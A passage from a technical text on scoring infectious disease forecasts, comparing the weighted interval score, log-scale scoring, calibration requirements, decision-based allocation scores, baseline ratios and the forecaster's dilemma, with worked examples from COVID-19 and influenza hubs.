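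This answer does not settle which proper score to use. Including the median in the score changed the order of B and C, and switching from the WIS to the logarithmic score reversed the order of F and G. Scoring the logarithms of the counts can also change a ranking. Even if the organisers announce the score before the season, they need a reason for their choice.

A good average score also depends on fair test conditions, which matter more when a program searches for the lowest score. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes ERA, a Google system in which language models write and revise programs to improve a numerical score, which for COVID-19 hospital admissions was the WIS. ERA checked its models on an earlier block of weeks, then used them to forecast the following period. Its forecasts for the 2024/25 season had a mean WIS of 25.9, 11% lower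 than the 29.1 of the CDC's ensemble.

The comparison was retrospective, however, and the two sides had different data. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, point out that the teams behind the CDC's ensemble had worked with the counts available each week, while Google's models used the later, corrected counts. They sorted about 1,430 combinations of state and week by how much the latest count had changed after the forecast date:

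| Later change in the latest count | Google's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

Where the data had hardly changed, the two were equally good. Just nine combinations with very large revisions accounted for 20% of the total difference. Bracher and Funk conclude that the leaked information explains nearly all of the improvement, though they still find it impressive that the system matched the ensemble.

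Reporting more measures would probably not have exposed the problem. Corrected data make the median more accurate too, so the absolute error would also have looked better. Bracher and Funk found the cause by dividing the targets into groups and comparing the scores within each.

A revised version of the system then submitted forecasts in real time during the 2025/26 season and topped the leader boards for all three diseases. Because the system had no access to later corrections, this is much stronger evidence that a program can optimise the WIS. It does not show that the resulting intervals are well calibrated.

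### Calibration as a condition for entry

The alternative is to accept only models with adequate coverage and then choose the one with the best score, as Funk and colleagues recommended after their Ebola evaluation. This protects users who take the stated probabilities literally. In the four-model example, however, it excludes D, the best-informed model, because a calibrated model would have four or fewer hits in ten less than 1% of the time. B passes because a calibrated model has about an 11% chance of ten hits in ten.

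The table shows the loss this exclusion would cause if a hospital prepared each week for the upper end of the 80% interval. It adds up the empty and missing beds over the ten weeks, then gives the total loss for two hospitals, counting each empty bed as one unit.

| Model | Empty beds | Missing beds | Cost if a missing bed costs 9 times as much | Cost if it costs 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
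| A | 155 | 5 | 200 | 255 |
| B | 250 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| C | 220 | 0 | 220 | 220 |
| D | 41 | 11 | 140 | 261 |
| D with wider intervals | 64 | 4 | 100 | 144 |

The upper end of an 80% interval is the 0.9 quantile, which is the right level to prepare for when a missing bed costs 9 times as much as an empty one. At that ratio, ranking the four original models by cost gives the same order as the interval score, and the hospital would save 60 by using D instead of A, despite D's poor coverage.

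When a missing bed costs 20 times as much as an empty one, D becomes the most expensive model and C the cheapest. C is biased and has the largest absolute error, but its forecasts are too high, which helps a hospital avoid shortages. At this ratio, the hospital should plan for a quantile of about 0.95, which these forecasts do not include. Once corrected, D is the cheapest at both ratios, so repairing this model, the most informative one, would have been better than excluding it.

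A strict condition can also rule out every model. In London, the 90% intervals of both epidemic models contained the observed count less than half the time, and even the baseline's did so only 79% of the time. Most of the models in the German and Polish hub were also overconfident. A public health agency that needs a forecast next week cannot wait for a model that meets the condition.

Calibration is therefore more useful as a condition for publishing intervals than for entering a ranking. An agency could widen a good model's intervals according to its past coverage, or publish only the median and state how large the errors have been. Early in an epidemic, the agency will not have enough past forecasts to do this reliably, so wide intervals with a clear warning are safer than narrow ones that hospitals might take literally.

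### Letting the user's decision set the score

The bed costs suggest scoring a forecast more directly, by the result of the decision it would have led to. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, distinguish the quality of a forecast, meaning its agreement with what happened, from its value for a particular decision. To compute their score, the evaluator states the loss from each possible action and outcome, finds the action with the lowest expected loss according to the forecast, and records the loss that action would have caused given what happened.

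Any score built this way is proper. If forecasters report what they believe, the evaluator chooses the action that is best according to those beliefs, and no other report can lead to a lower expected loss.

The quantile score fits this scheme. If each bed costs C to provide and each missing bed causes a loss of L, the best number of beds is the quantile at level 1 − C/L. The WIS averages over many such levels, so it corresponds to a group of imaginary users with different costs. Gerding and colleagues point out that the usual weights were chosen to approximate the CRPS, not to match a public health decision.

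Their own score concerns a different problem, in which an authority divides K units of a resource, such as ventilators, among several regions to minimise the total unmet need. Moving one unit from region 1 to region 2 helps if region 2 would otherwise run short, and does harm if region 1 then runs short. The best division therefore makes the forecast probability of a shortage equal in every region. Each region receives the quantile of its own forecast at the same level, chosen so that the allocations add up to K.

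The allocation score is the total unmet need after the event, minus the part that nobody could have avoided with only K units. The best possible score is zero.

Gerding and colleagues illustrate this with two regions whose forecasts are exponential distributions with means of 1 and 4. Every quantile of an exponential distribution is proportional to its mean, so with 10 units to distribute, the regions get 2 and 8, and each has about an 86% chance of receiving enough. If the actual needs are 1 and 10, the second region is 2 units short. One unit of that shortfall was unavoidable because the total need was 11, so the allocation score is 2 − 1 = 1.

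A second forecast with means of 2 and 8 gives the same division and score. Its average CRPS is about 1.5, against 2.4 for the original, because it comes much closer to the need of 10. The allocation score depends on whether the forecast gets the regions' relative needs right, and may not reflect an error in the overall level. That is reasonable when the supply is fixed, but not when an authority is still deciding how many ventilators to buy.

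Gerding and colleagues applied the score to forecasts of US hospital admissions two weeks ahead during the first Omicron wave. They imagined that the country had 15,000 units of a resource and that each new patient needed one. For comparison, they also divided the units by population, without any forecast. These are the averages over 13 weeks:

| Method | Allocation score | WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 389 | 70 |
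| Division by population | 464 | none |
| Trained ensemble | 483 | 87 |
| CU-select | 502 | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 526 | 67 |
| Hub baseline | 594 | 93 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 643 | 112 |
| MUNI-ARIMA | 707 | 116 |
| JHUAPL-Gecko | 929 | 110 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 1,473 | 155 |

The models rank similarly by WIS and by allocation score, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 and the same four models leading on both. However, JHUAPL-SLPHospEns, which had the best WIS, was fourth among the models on the allocation score. Only the Hub's main ensemble did better than dividing the units by population, which cannot be seen from a ranking by WIS.

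The rankings differed much more in a single week. For 3 January 2022, near the national peak, the rank correlation between the two scores was only about 0.3. JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS of ten models but the third-worst allocation score. Its wide intervals often contained the counts, but allocating by its forecasts would have sent too many units to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan and too few to Florida and California. CU-select had the best allocation score but only the fourth-best WIS. Its forecasts were too low in general, but it was better at predicting which states would need relatively more.

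These results come from one wave and a hypothetical decision. The score depends on the assumed supply and tends to be highest when supply is close to total need, because how the supply is divided matters most then. Gerding and colleagues found the rankings fairly stable across different supplies in the week they examined. Their score does not account for fairness, and it assumes that the allocation does not change how many people fall ill, so it is unsuitable for vaccines used to prevent infection.

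Such a score is also difficult to apply to old forecasts. The Hub had collected only quantiles, so Gerding and colleagues had to estimate the rest of each distribution. They note that a score applied afterwards is no longer proper, because the teams did not know it would be used. A hub could avoid this by announcing the score in advance and asking each team to submit its proposed allocation with its forecast.

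An authority with a specific, recurring decision has good reason to score forecasts by how well they serve that decision, even if the resulting ranking differs from the WIS ranking. A hub has many users, and some of them, such as officials who inform the public about an outbreak, cannot express their losses as a number. The WIS remains a sensible default for ranking a hub's models, provided that the hub reports coverage and bias alongside it. Gerding and colleagues also suggest that hubs add scores for specific decisions, so that users can see whether the best-ranked model would have served them well.

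## Comparing models across large and small places

Suppose a model forecasts 1,200 hospital admissions in a large region and 20 in a small one, and hospitals then report 1,000 and 10. The errors are 200 and 10, so the average error is 105. A perfect forecast for the small region would have lowered the average to 100, as would a 5% reduction in the large region's error.

The average WIS is also measured in admissions, so it too depends mainly on the most populous places and the weeks with the highest counts. National totals would dominate it even more, which is why Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) left them out of their summary scores in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*.

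The main alternative is to score forecasts on the log scale. The evaluator adds 1 to every predictive quantile and to the observed count, takes natural logarithms, and computes the usual scores. In the example, the error in the large region becomes log(1,201) − log(1,001) = 0.18, and the error in the small region becomes log(21) − log(11) = 0.65. The small region contributes about 3.5 times as much to the average as the large one, instead of one-twentieth as much.

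### The case for scoring the counts themselves

Bracher and colleagues think that large counts should dominate a model's overall score. Forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur gives the same percentage error as forecasting 2 when 4 occur, but they think the error of 200 deaths deserves a larger penalty. A national agency that buys drugs or moves staff would agree, because its losses depend on the number of patients.

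Errors on the natural scale are also easier for a hospital manager to understand, since an average error of 105 admissions needs less explanation than an average of 0.41 on the log scale. But 105 describes neither region well, and a ranking that depends mainly on the largest regions is of little use to the manager of a small hospital.

On the natural scale, a region's weight in the average also depends on how predictable its admissions are. If two regions have the same expected number of admissions, the less predictable one will usually have larger errors and so more influence on the average, even though its patients are no more important.

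### The case for the log scale

In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) recommend reporting scores on the log scale alongside the natural scale. They base this on arguments about relative error, epidemic growth and the variance of counts.

The difference between the logarithms of two positive counts depends only on the ratio of the counts. A forecast that is 20% too high has a log error of 0.18 whether the count is 100 or 100,000. For larger misses, the log error stays close to the symmetric percentage error, which divides the error by the average of the forecast and the count. If the forecast is 20 and the count is 10, the symmetric error is 10/15 = 0.67, and the log error without the added 1 is 0.69. Forecasting double the count and forecasting half of it give log errors of the same size, but ordinary percentage errors of 100% and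 50%.

The argument from growth starts from the fact that infections multiply. Suppose a region has y₀ admissions this week and its admissions grow at an average rate r, so that it has y₀ × exp(rt) after t weeks. One forecaster's growth rate is too low by ε and another's is too high by ε. Their absolute errors are

too low: y₀ × exp(rt) × (1 − exp(−εt))

too high: y₀ × exp(rt) × (exp(εt) − 1)

Since exp(εt) − 1 equals exp(εt) × (1 − exp(−εt)), the upper error is always larger than the lower one, by a factor of exp(εt). The natural scale therefore penalises overestimating growth more than underestimating it by the same amount.

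For example, suppose a region has 100 admissions now and a true growth rate of 0.3 per week, so it has 332 after four weeks. A forecaster who assumes a rate of 0.1 predicts 149, which is 183 too low. One who assumes 0.5 predicts 739, which is 407 too high. The first error is 0.45, or exp(−0.8), times the size of the second. On the log scale without an added constant, both errors have size εt = 0.8, the error in the growth rate multiplied by the number of weeks.

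This asymmetry doesn't encourage honest forecasters to predict low, because the median minimises the expected absolute error on both scales. It matters when an evaluator compares forecasters who are wrong in different directions. If the purpose is to find out who understands transmission best, the two forecasters in the example did equally well. But a hospital that prepared for 739 patients and received 332 might reasonably consider the larger absolute error worse.

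The argument from variance is that a perfect forecast gets a worse score in a large place than in a small one. If a forecaster knows the true distribution, and it is roughly normal with standard deviation σ, the expected CRPS is about σ/√π. The standard deviation of counts usually rises with their mean μ. How fast it rises determines which transformation makes the expected score the same everywhere:

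- If the variance is proportional to μ², the logarithm does so.
- If the variance is proportional to μ, as for a Poisson distribution, the square root does so.

The table applies the approximations of Bosse and colleagues to perfect forecasts for a small and a large place. The negative binomial distribution has size 10.

| True distribution | Mean | Expected score, natural scale | Square root | Logarithm |
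|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 60 | 4.4 | 0.28 | 0.073 |
| Poisson | 6,000 | 44 | 0.28 | 0.007 |
| Negative binomial | 60 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Negative binomial | 6,000 | 1,071 | 6.9 | 0.18 |

With negative binomial counts, the large place's score is about 93 times the small place's on the natural scale, although both forecasts are perfect. Taking logarithms makes the two scores nearly equal. With Poisson counts, taking logarithms overcorrects and makes the small place's score ten times the large place's. The right transformation therefore depends on how real forecast errors grow with the counts.

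### The European hub

Bosse and colleagues examined this with forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. They used seven models, including the hub's ensemble and baseline, that had regularly forecast cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead in 32 locations. The forecasts covered 92 weeks from March 2021 to December 2022.

They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the ensemble's WIS against the logarithm of its predictive median. A slope of 1 would favour log-transforming the counts, and a slope of 0.5 would favour taking their square root. The slopes were between 0.83 and 0.89, depending on the target and horizon, so the logarithm was the better choice but slightly overcorrected. They estimated that, for cases two weeks ahead, the WIS of a forecast with a median of 100,000 is about 3,200 times that of a forecast with a median of 10 on the natural scale, about 35 times after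 a square-root transformation, and about half on the log scale.

For single targets, the models ranked in mostly the same order on both scales. Rankings by average score differed considerably between the scales, and more so at longer horizons. The difference therefore came mainly from how each scale weights the targets. The ensemble ranked best on both scales. In two-week-ahead forecasts of cases, the ILM-EKF model did better on the log scale because that scale penalized its overpredictions less. The baseline did worse because it often gave substantial probability to zero, which made its intervals very wide in relative terms.

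The log scale also changes how much each week counts within the same place. In Germany, forecasts that kept rising after the peak in spring 2022 contributed heavily to the natural-scale score. On the log scale, these errors counted for less, and the failure to predict the rise from very low numbers in July 2021 counted for more.

The analysis uses fairly tidy data. Bosse and colleagues removed about 13% of the observations, mostly because the hub had marked them as anomalies. They also removed fewer than 0.2% of each model's forecasts because their errors were extreme enough to distort the averages. They removed these forecasts to illustrate the effect of the logarithm, and advise against doing so in an ordinary evaluation.

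### Influenza forecasts on both scales

Mathis and colleagues scored US influenza forecasts on both scales and found no notable differences in performance. The same five models led on both scales in each season. Further down the table, however, some models moved a long way. These are results for 2022–23, where a relative WIS below 1 is better than the baseline:

| Model | Relative WIS, natural scale | Relative WIS, log scale | 95% intervals that held |
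|---|---|---|---|
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 0.61 | 0.66 | 78% |
| FluSight ensemble | 0.77 | 0.74 | 81% |
| CEPH-Rtrend_fluH | 0.84 | 1.07 | 78% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 74% |
| JHU_IDD-CovidSP | 1.88 | 0.82 | 80% |

JHU_IDD-CovidSP was the worst of 18 models on the natural scale, but better than the baseline and most other models on the log scale. The more likely cause is a limited number of very large errors in many places, which the logarithm shrinks. A few large states probably don't explain the difference, because the model beat the baseline in only 31% of jurisdictions on the natural scale. A user who needs to avoid very large errors should be wary of the model, although its log score and coverage look respectable.

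The log scale has since become the standard for these forecasts. CDC used it for the main ranking of the 2023–24 season, and *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (2026) uses it for every season that had hospital admissions as the target. Only one model did better than the FluSight ensemble in CDC's 2023–24 ranking. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, which sums the WIS on the natural scale, ranks the ensemble eighth of 32 for the same season. The two rankings include different sets of models, so the scale may not explain the whole difference, but it helps to check which scale an evaluation used before quoting a rank.

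### Zeros, the added constant and the square root

Zero has no logarithm, so evaluators add a constant to every forecast and observation before taking logarithms. The constant is usually 1, but this choice affects how much weight small places get. The table shows the errors from the opening example on several scales.

| Scale | 1,200 forecast, 1,000 observed | 20 forecast, 10 observed |
|---|---|---|
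| Natural | 200 | 10 |
| Square root | 3.02 | 1.31 |
| log(x + 100) | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| log(x + 10) | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| log(x + 1) | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| log(x + 0.001) | 0.18 | 0.69 |

The large region's error is still larger with a constant of 100, but the small region's error is larger with a constant of 10 or less. A very large constant gives almost the same relative weights as the natural scale. As a rule of thumb, Bosse and colleagues suggest that the constant has little effect on counts more than 5 times its size and a negligible effect on counts more than 50 times its size.

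A very small constant inflates errors when counts are near zero. If a model forecasts one death and none occurs, the error is 0.69 with a constant of 1 but 6.9 with a constant of 0.001. When Bosse and colleagues tried 0.001, the smallest locations had the most weight.

Wide intervals that reach zero have a similar problem. On the log(x + 1) scale, an interval from 0 to 20 admissions has a width of log(21) − log(1) = 3.0, about the same as an interval from 1,000 to 21,000. Adding 10 instead of 1 before taking the log reduces the first interval's width to 1.1. A small county can easily have no admissions one week and several the next, and a forecast that reflects this shouldn't look far worse than one for a large state. The larger penalty may be fair if zero was never plausible.

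The square root needs no added constant and is a compromise between the two scales. It suits places where chance variation between individual patients causes most of the uncertainty. In the European data, it still gave large places most of the weight. Bosse and colleagues suggest plotting each place's average score under several transformations to show which places would decide the ranking.

Evaluators can also add up scores from several scales, using weights they announce in advance. The total is still proper because an honest forecast has the best expected score on each scale.

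### Transforming before scoring

A proper score stays proper when the forecast and the count are log-transformed before scoring, because this only changes the target from the number of admissions to its logarithm. A forecast that matches a team's beliefs therefore has the best expected score on both scales. Teams don't need to submit anything new, because the logarithm of a 0.95 quantile is the 0.95 quantile of the logarithm.

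The evaluator must choose the transformation without using the forecast or the outcome. The evaluator can divide both the forecast and the outcome by the region's population or by the last count known on the forecast date, but can't divide the score by the count that later occurs, because that count is the outcome.

Suppose a forecaster believes that 10, 20 and 40 admissions are equally likely, so the median is 20. If the evaluator divides the absolute error by the observed count, reporting 20 has an expected score of (10/10 + 0 + 20/40)/3 = 0.50. Reporting 10 has an expected score of (0 + 10/20 + 30/40)/3 = 0.42, which is better. The forecaster does best by reporting the lowest of the three numbers, despite believing there is a two-thirds chance of more admissions.

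The same happens with scores for whole distributions. Dividing the score by the count y weights each possible outcome by 1/y. A forecaster who believes the probabilities are p(y) then gets the best expected score by reporting probabilities proportional to p(y)/y. In the example, these are 57%, 29% and 14% instead of one-third each. Forecasters therefore benefit from understating the risk of a large outbreak.

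Taking the logarithm after scoring also makes the score improper. Bosse and colleagues simulated outcomes whose logarithms had a standard deviation of 1. Forecasters who reported that standard deviation had the best average CRPS, but those who reported 0.9 had the best average logarithm of the CRPS. Averaging the logarithms of scores therefore rewards intervals that are somewhat too narrow.

The two procedures are easy to confuse. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a study of West Nile virus forecasts, takes the logarithm of a model's WIS divided by the baseline's and attributes this to the FluSight convention, but FluSight takes the logarithm of the counts before scoring the forecasts. Taking the logarithm of a ratio between two overall averages doesn't change which model is ahead, though averaging such logarithms over many targets can.

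CDC's method has a related weakness. It scores log-transformed counts, then compares the geometric mean of a model's WIS with the baseline's. Taking a geometric mean amounts to averaging the logarithms of the scores, so it too favours overconfidence if evaluators take it over individual forecasts. The effect may be small in practice, but an ordinary average of the scores of the log-transformed counts would avoid it.

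### Percentages, rates and scaled scores

The familiar mean absolute percentage error divides by the observed count, so it has the fault described above. It is also undefined when the count is zero.

Using percentage error can also change which model ranks first. In *Forecasting Influenza with the Long Short-Term Memory Model*, which evaluates 1,924 forecasts for the US military health system, a neural network had the lowest median WIS, but a vector autoregression, a standard statistical model for several series at once, had the lowest median percentage error. Percentage error doesn't account for the forecast intervals, so the two measures could disagree even if every place were the same size.

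Dividing by population is safer. Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026) plots the mean WIS per capita for US hospital admissions. If the large region in the opening example has 5 million inhabitants and the small one has 50,000, their errors are 4 and 20 admissions per 100,000 people. Rates adjust for population size but not for the size of the epidemic, so a place with an intense outbreak can still dominate the average.

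The M4 and M5 competitions, which compared forecasts of thousands of business and other time series, used scaled scores instead. Bracher and colleagues describe M5's measure as a scaled version of the WIS, based on the median and four intervals. Both competitions divided the score for each series by that series' average absolute change in past data, which in M5 was the change from one day to the next. If past weekly admissions typically changed by 100 in the large region and by 5 in the small one, the errors of 200 and 10 both become 2.

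The scale depends only on past data, so the score stays proper. But the scale can be unsuitable for epidemics, because after a quiet summer the average past change may be close to zero, and the first weeks of a wave will then produce very large scores. M5 also weighted the series by the value of their sales after scaling. A hub could similarly weight places by population, which would make each place's importance an explicit choice rather than a side effect of its counts.

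### Ratios to a baseline in each place

Another remedy is to divide a model's average WIS in each place by the baseline's average there. If a model scores 150 against the baseline's 200 in a large state, and 8 against 10 in a small one, the ratios are 0.75 and 0.80. Averaging these ratios gives both states equal weight, whereas dividing the model's overall average by the baseline's gives a result that depends mostly on the large state, because its scores are much larger.

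Such ratios show how reliable a model is across places. In the 2022–23 influenza season, the FluSight ensemble's ratios ranged from 0.63 to 1.00, so it was never worse than the baseline. Mathis and colleagues found ratios from 0.32 to 12.35 across all the models.

However, Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024) point out in *When are predictions useful?* that the baseline's performance varies greatly between places and periods, so the same ratio to the baseline can mean different things. In 2023–24, CDC found higher relative scores in less populous jurisdictions, such as Alaska and Puerto Rico, even on the log scale. Models may really have been worse there, but small counts also vary more by chance relative to their size, which leaves a good model less room to improve on the "no change" baseline.

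Ratios for single targets are much less stable. If the baseline is almost exactly right, its score is close to zero and the ratio becomes huge. The baseline's score also depends on the outcome, so dividing by it for each target can make a proper score improper. Bosse and colleagues note that even ratios of averages are not strictly proper, but consider them largely unproblematic. Evaluators also use ratios on shared targets when teams skip some forecasts.

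### Ranks in English hospitals

Ranking the models separately for each target entirely removes the effect of count size on the comparison. *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* (Meakin, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) did this for up to 129 NHS Trusts, small groups of hospitals in England. National admissions ranged from fewer than 100 a day in August 2020 to 3,895 on 12 January 2021, and the models' absolute errors mostly rose and fell with admissions.

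The study compared five methods on 7,701 targets, each a combination of a Trust, one of 30 forecast dates and a horizon of 7 or 14 days. One method used only past admissions. Another was a regression on local cases from a week earlier. A third, the convolution model, calculated admissions from cases and the delay before patients reach hospital. An ensemble averaged the quantiles of these three methods, and a baseline predicted no change.

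The ensemble ranked first for only 12% of the targets, while the convolution model ranked first for 43% and the regression for 34%. Yet the ensemble had the best average WIS at both horizons, 29% lower than the baseline's at 7 days and 24% lower at 14 days. The convolution model sometimes scored very badly, despite ranking first most often. It was the best of the three individual methods at 7 days but worse than the baseline at 14 days.

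The ensemble is consistent partly because an ensemble that averages its members' quantiles never has a worse WIS on any target than the average of its members' scores. It therefore cannot rank last, but it usually ranks first only if some members forecast too high and others too low. In this study it ranked first or second for 57% of the targets.

Comparing average scores within each Trust gave a clearer result. At a 7-day horizon, the ensemble was the best method in 72 of the 129 Trusts, compared with 34 for the convolution model, and the ensemble beat the baseline in all but one Trust. Unlike ranks, which count narrow and large wins equally, these averages reflect how badly a method fails.

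Rewarding teams by rank is also improper. A team that wants to come first as often as possible should try to differ from its competitors, and it loses nothing extra when it fails by a wide margin. The share of first places is therefore a poor way to choose a model for a hospital. The whole distribution of ranks is more informative. Mathis and colleagues rescale ranks from 0 for the worst model to 1 for the best, because the number of models varies between targets. Several influenza models ranked mostly in either the top or the bottom quarter, which their average scores would not show.

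### Scoring by the error a hospital can absorb

Marshall and colleagues propose the Weighted Contextual Interval Score, which compares errors with what a user could cope with. The evaluator chooses a threshold δ, the error at which a forecast stops being useful. For the median m and the observed count y, the score is

min(|m − y| / δ, 1)

For each interval it is

min((α/2) × interval score / δ, 1)

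The final score is the simple average of these values. It ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a useless one.

In the earlier example, the forecast had a median of 60 and hospitals reported 100 admissions. Its interval scores were 134 at the 50% level and 250 at the 90% level. If the hospitals can absorb an error of 50, the median contributes 40/50 = 0.80, the 50% interval 33.5/50 = 0.67 and the 90% interval 12.5/50 = 0.25, for an average of 0.57. If they can absorb an error of only 20, the median and the 50% interval each contribute the maximum of 1 and the 90% interval contributes 0.63, for an average of 0.88.

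Marshall and colleagues applied the score to forecasts of occupied COVID-19 beds at 42 Maryland hospitals, ranging from 30 to 919 beds. They set δ to each hospital's typical daily change in capacity multiplied by the number of days ahead. For the hospital they show in detail, forecasts 14 days ahead generally scored better than forecasts 2 days ahead, despite their wider intervals, because the hospital had more time to correct a mistake. This makes sense for a planner, but it doesn't mean the 14-day forecasts were more accurate.

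They also scored the US hub's four-week-ahead forecasts of state hospital admissions from May 2021 to May 2022. They based δ on past changes in each state's bed capacity. Usefulness dropped substantially when admissions rose or fell quickly, and it varied more over time than between states. The common scale from 0 to 1 made this easy to see in one chart.

The limit of 1 makes the score improper. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance of exactly 20 admissions and a 60% chance of between 50 and 150, spread evenly over that range. The median is about 67. If δ is 10, reporting 67 has an expected score of 0.94, because the outcome will probably be more than 10 away. Reporting 20 has a better expected score, 0.60, even though it ignores the more likely and more dangerous possibility. Marshall and colleagues therefore intend the score only for judging in retrospect how useful forecasts were, not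 for competitions. The score also depends on δ, so an evaluator should justify the threshold by real capacity and report results for other values.

### What coverage and bias add

Coverage and bias are the same on the natural and log scales. If a count lies between two quantiles, its logarithm lies between their logarithms, and the probabilities above and below it don't change. Both measures also give each target equal weight, however large its count. If a model has a good average WIS but its intervals miss the observed count too often in most small states, coverage will show this. Bias can show that a model's forecasts are usually too high across a hub, even if the signed errors are dominated by a few large states where its forecasts were too low.

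Giving every place equal weight can mislead when many places are small, because rounding raises coverage at low counts. In the county that expects one death a week, the correct 50% interval covers 92% of outcomes. Suppose a hub has 10 such counties and 40 larger places where a model's 50% intervals cover only 40% of outcomes. The overall coverage is (10 × 92% + 40 × 40%)/50 = 50.4%, very close to the intended 50%, although the model is overconfident in every larger place. Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting coverage separately for low and high counts.

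The way evaluators round forecasts can add to the problem. Mathis and colleagues rounded quantiles below the median down and those above it up, so that no team's interval would miss the observed count by less than one admission. This is fair to teams that submit fractions, but it widens intervals by up to two admissions, which is trivial in California during a peak but substantial in a state where only three are expected.

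Low counts also often exactly equal a submitted quantile, so it is unclear which bin they belong in when plotting a histogram of the probability integral transform. Bracher and colleagues suggest dividing such an observation between neighbouring bins. If it equals one quantile, the bins on either side get half each. If it equals two, the bin between them gets half and the two outer bins get a quarter each.

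## Comparing models across growth, peak and decline

Suppose a hospital receives forecasts for 50 weeks, and admissions grow in 10 of them and fall in the other 40. The 90% intervals contain the actual count in 6 of the 10 weeks of growth and 39 of the 40 weeks of decline. Overall coverage is 45 out of 50, or 90%, but coverage is only 60% during growth, when the hospital most needs a reliable forecast, and 97.5% during decline.

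Separate results for each phase would show this. But evaluators often label the phases after they know what happened, which can make a bad forecaster look better than a perfect one.

### What a pooled average hides

Models that extrapolate the recent trend do well while it lasts and badly when it ends. Suppose weekly admissions are 50, 100, 200, 400, 200, 100, 50 and 25. One model predicts that last week's doubling or halving will repeat, and another predicts no change. These are their forecasts from the third week on:

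| Admissions | Extrapolation | Error | No change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 too low |
| 400 | 400 | 0 | 200 | 200 too low |
| 200 | 800 | 600 too high | 400 | 200 too high |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 100 too high |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 too high |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 | 25 too high |

Extrapolation has the lower mean absolute error, 100 against 112.5, although it predicted 800 admissions in a week that had 200. If the evaluation had ended with that week, the no-change model would have had the lower mean error, 167 against 200. The ranking depends on how many weeks of steady decline the evaluation includes.

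Real models fail in the same way. *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes* compares models on outbreaks in five cities. Two of the models projected continued exponential growth and predicted far too many cases around the peak. In New York City, one of these had an average CRPS above 4,000 cases at that stage. Models that allowed for a slowdown had small errors throughout.

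The mix of phases also differs between evaluations. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compares CDC's influenza ensemble with versions that give more weight to models with good recent scores. Some versions needed six weeks of past forecasts to start, and the 2022–23 season peaked early, so the comparison for that season mostly covers the decline. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained only 81% of the national counts in those weeks, so the decline is not always easy to forecast.

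Scoring on the log scale gives missed upswings more weight, but the average score still doesn't show when a model failed. A manager deciding whether to open another ward while admissions are rising needs to know how well forecasts issued during earlier rises performed.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose a hospital has 100 admissions this week and will have either 150 or 67 next week, with equal chance. An honest forecaster issues an 80% interval from 67 to 150. An exaggerating forecaster always issues 145 to 155. Their interval scores are:

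| Weeks judged | Honest forecaster | Exaggerating forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, 150 admissions | 83 | 10 |
| Decline, 67 admissions | 83 | 790 |
| All weeks | 83 | 400 |

In a week of decline, the count is 78 below the exaggerating forecaster's interval, which adds a penalty of 780 to the interval's width of 10. Over all weeks, the honest forecaster scores far better. But if evaluators judge only the growth weeks, the exaggerating forecaster scores much better, with perfect coverage and a very narrow interval, despite knowing nothing about which weeks would bring growth.

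*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) names this problem. Forecasters who expect to be judged only after a disaster do best by always predicting one. Restricting a score to certain outcomes rewards forecasters for reporting probabilities as if only those outcomes could happen. Dividing a score by the observed count also distorts forecasts, because it too weights the score by the outcome.

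Lerch and colleagues showed the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each drawn from a normal distribution whose mean varied from case to case. The perfect forecaster knew the mean, and the unconditional forecaster always issued the long-run distribution of outcomes. The extremist added 2.5 to the perfect forecast, a large error given that the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1.

| Forecaster | Average CRPS, all outcomes | Average CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes |
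|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist scored by far the worst overall but the best on the largest outcomes. This reversal happened only when outcomes were hard to predict. When the mean explained most of the variation, the perfect forecaster also scored best on the largest outcomes. The reversal is therefore probably a bigger problem for forecasts of cases four weeks ahead than for forecasts of deaths one week ahead.

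Selecting forecasts by outcome distorts the results even if no forecaster exaggerates. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) explains this with supermarket sales, and the same reasoning applies to deaths. Suppose half the counties in a state expect one death a week and the other half expect three, and the forecasts are perfect. Among the counties that report no deaths, the average forecast was 1.2, which looks too high. Among those that report five, it was 2.9, which looks much too low. If the evaluator groups the counties by forecast instead, the average outcomes are one and three, matching the forecasts.

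Similarly, if the honest forecaster's median is 100, it is 50 too low in every week of growth and 33 too high in every week of decline. Underprediction in growth and overprediction in decline are therefore not necessarily signs of a fault, because a perfect forecaster would show the same pattern.

Hindsight can lower coverage too, but only to a limited extent. With calibrated 90% intervals, 5% of counts fall above the interval. If growth weeks make up 20% of all weeks and include every one of these misses, coverage in growth is 1 − 0.05/0.20 = 75%, provided that no count in a growth week falls below its interval. In general, the lowest coverage that a calibrated model should have in growth weeks is

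1 − (α/2) / (share of weeks with growth)

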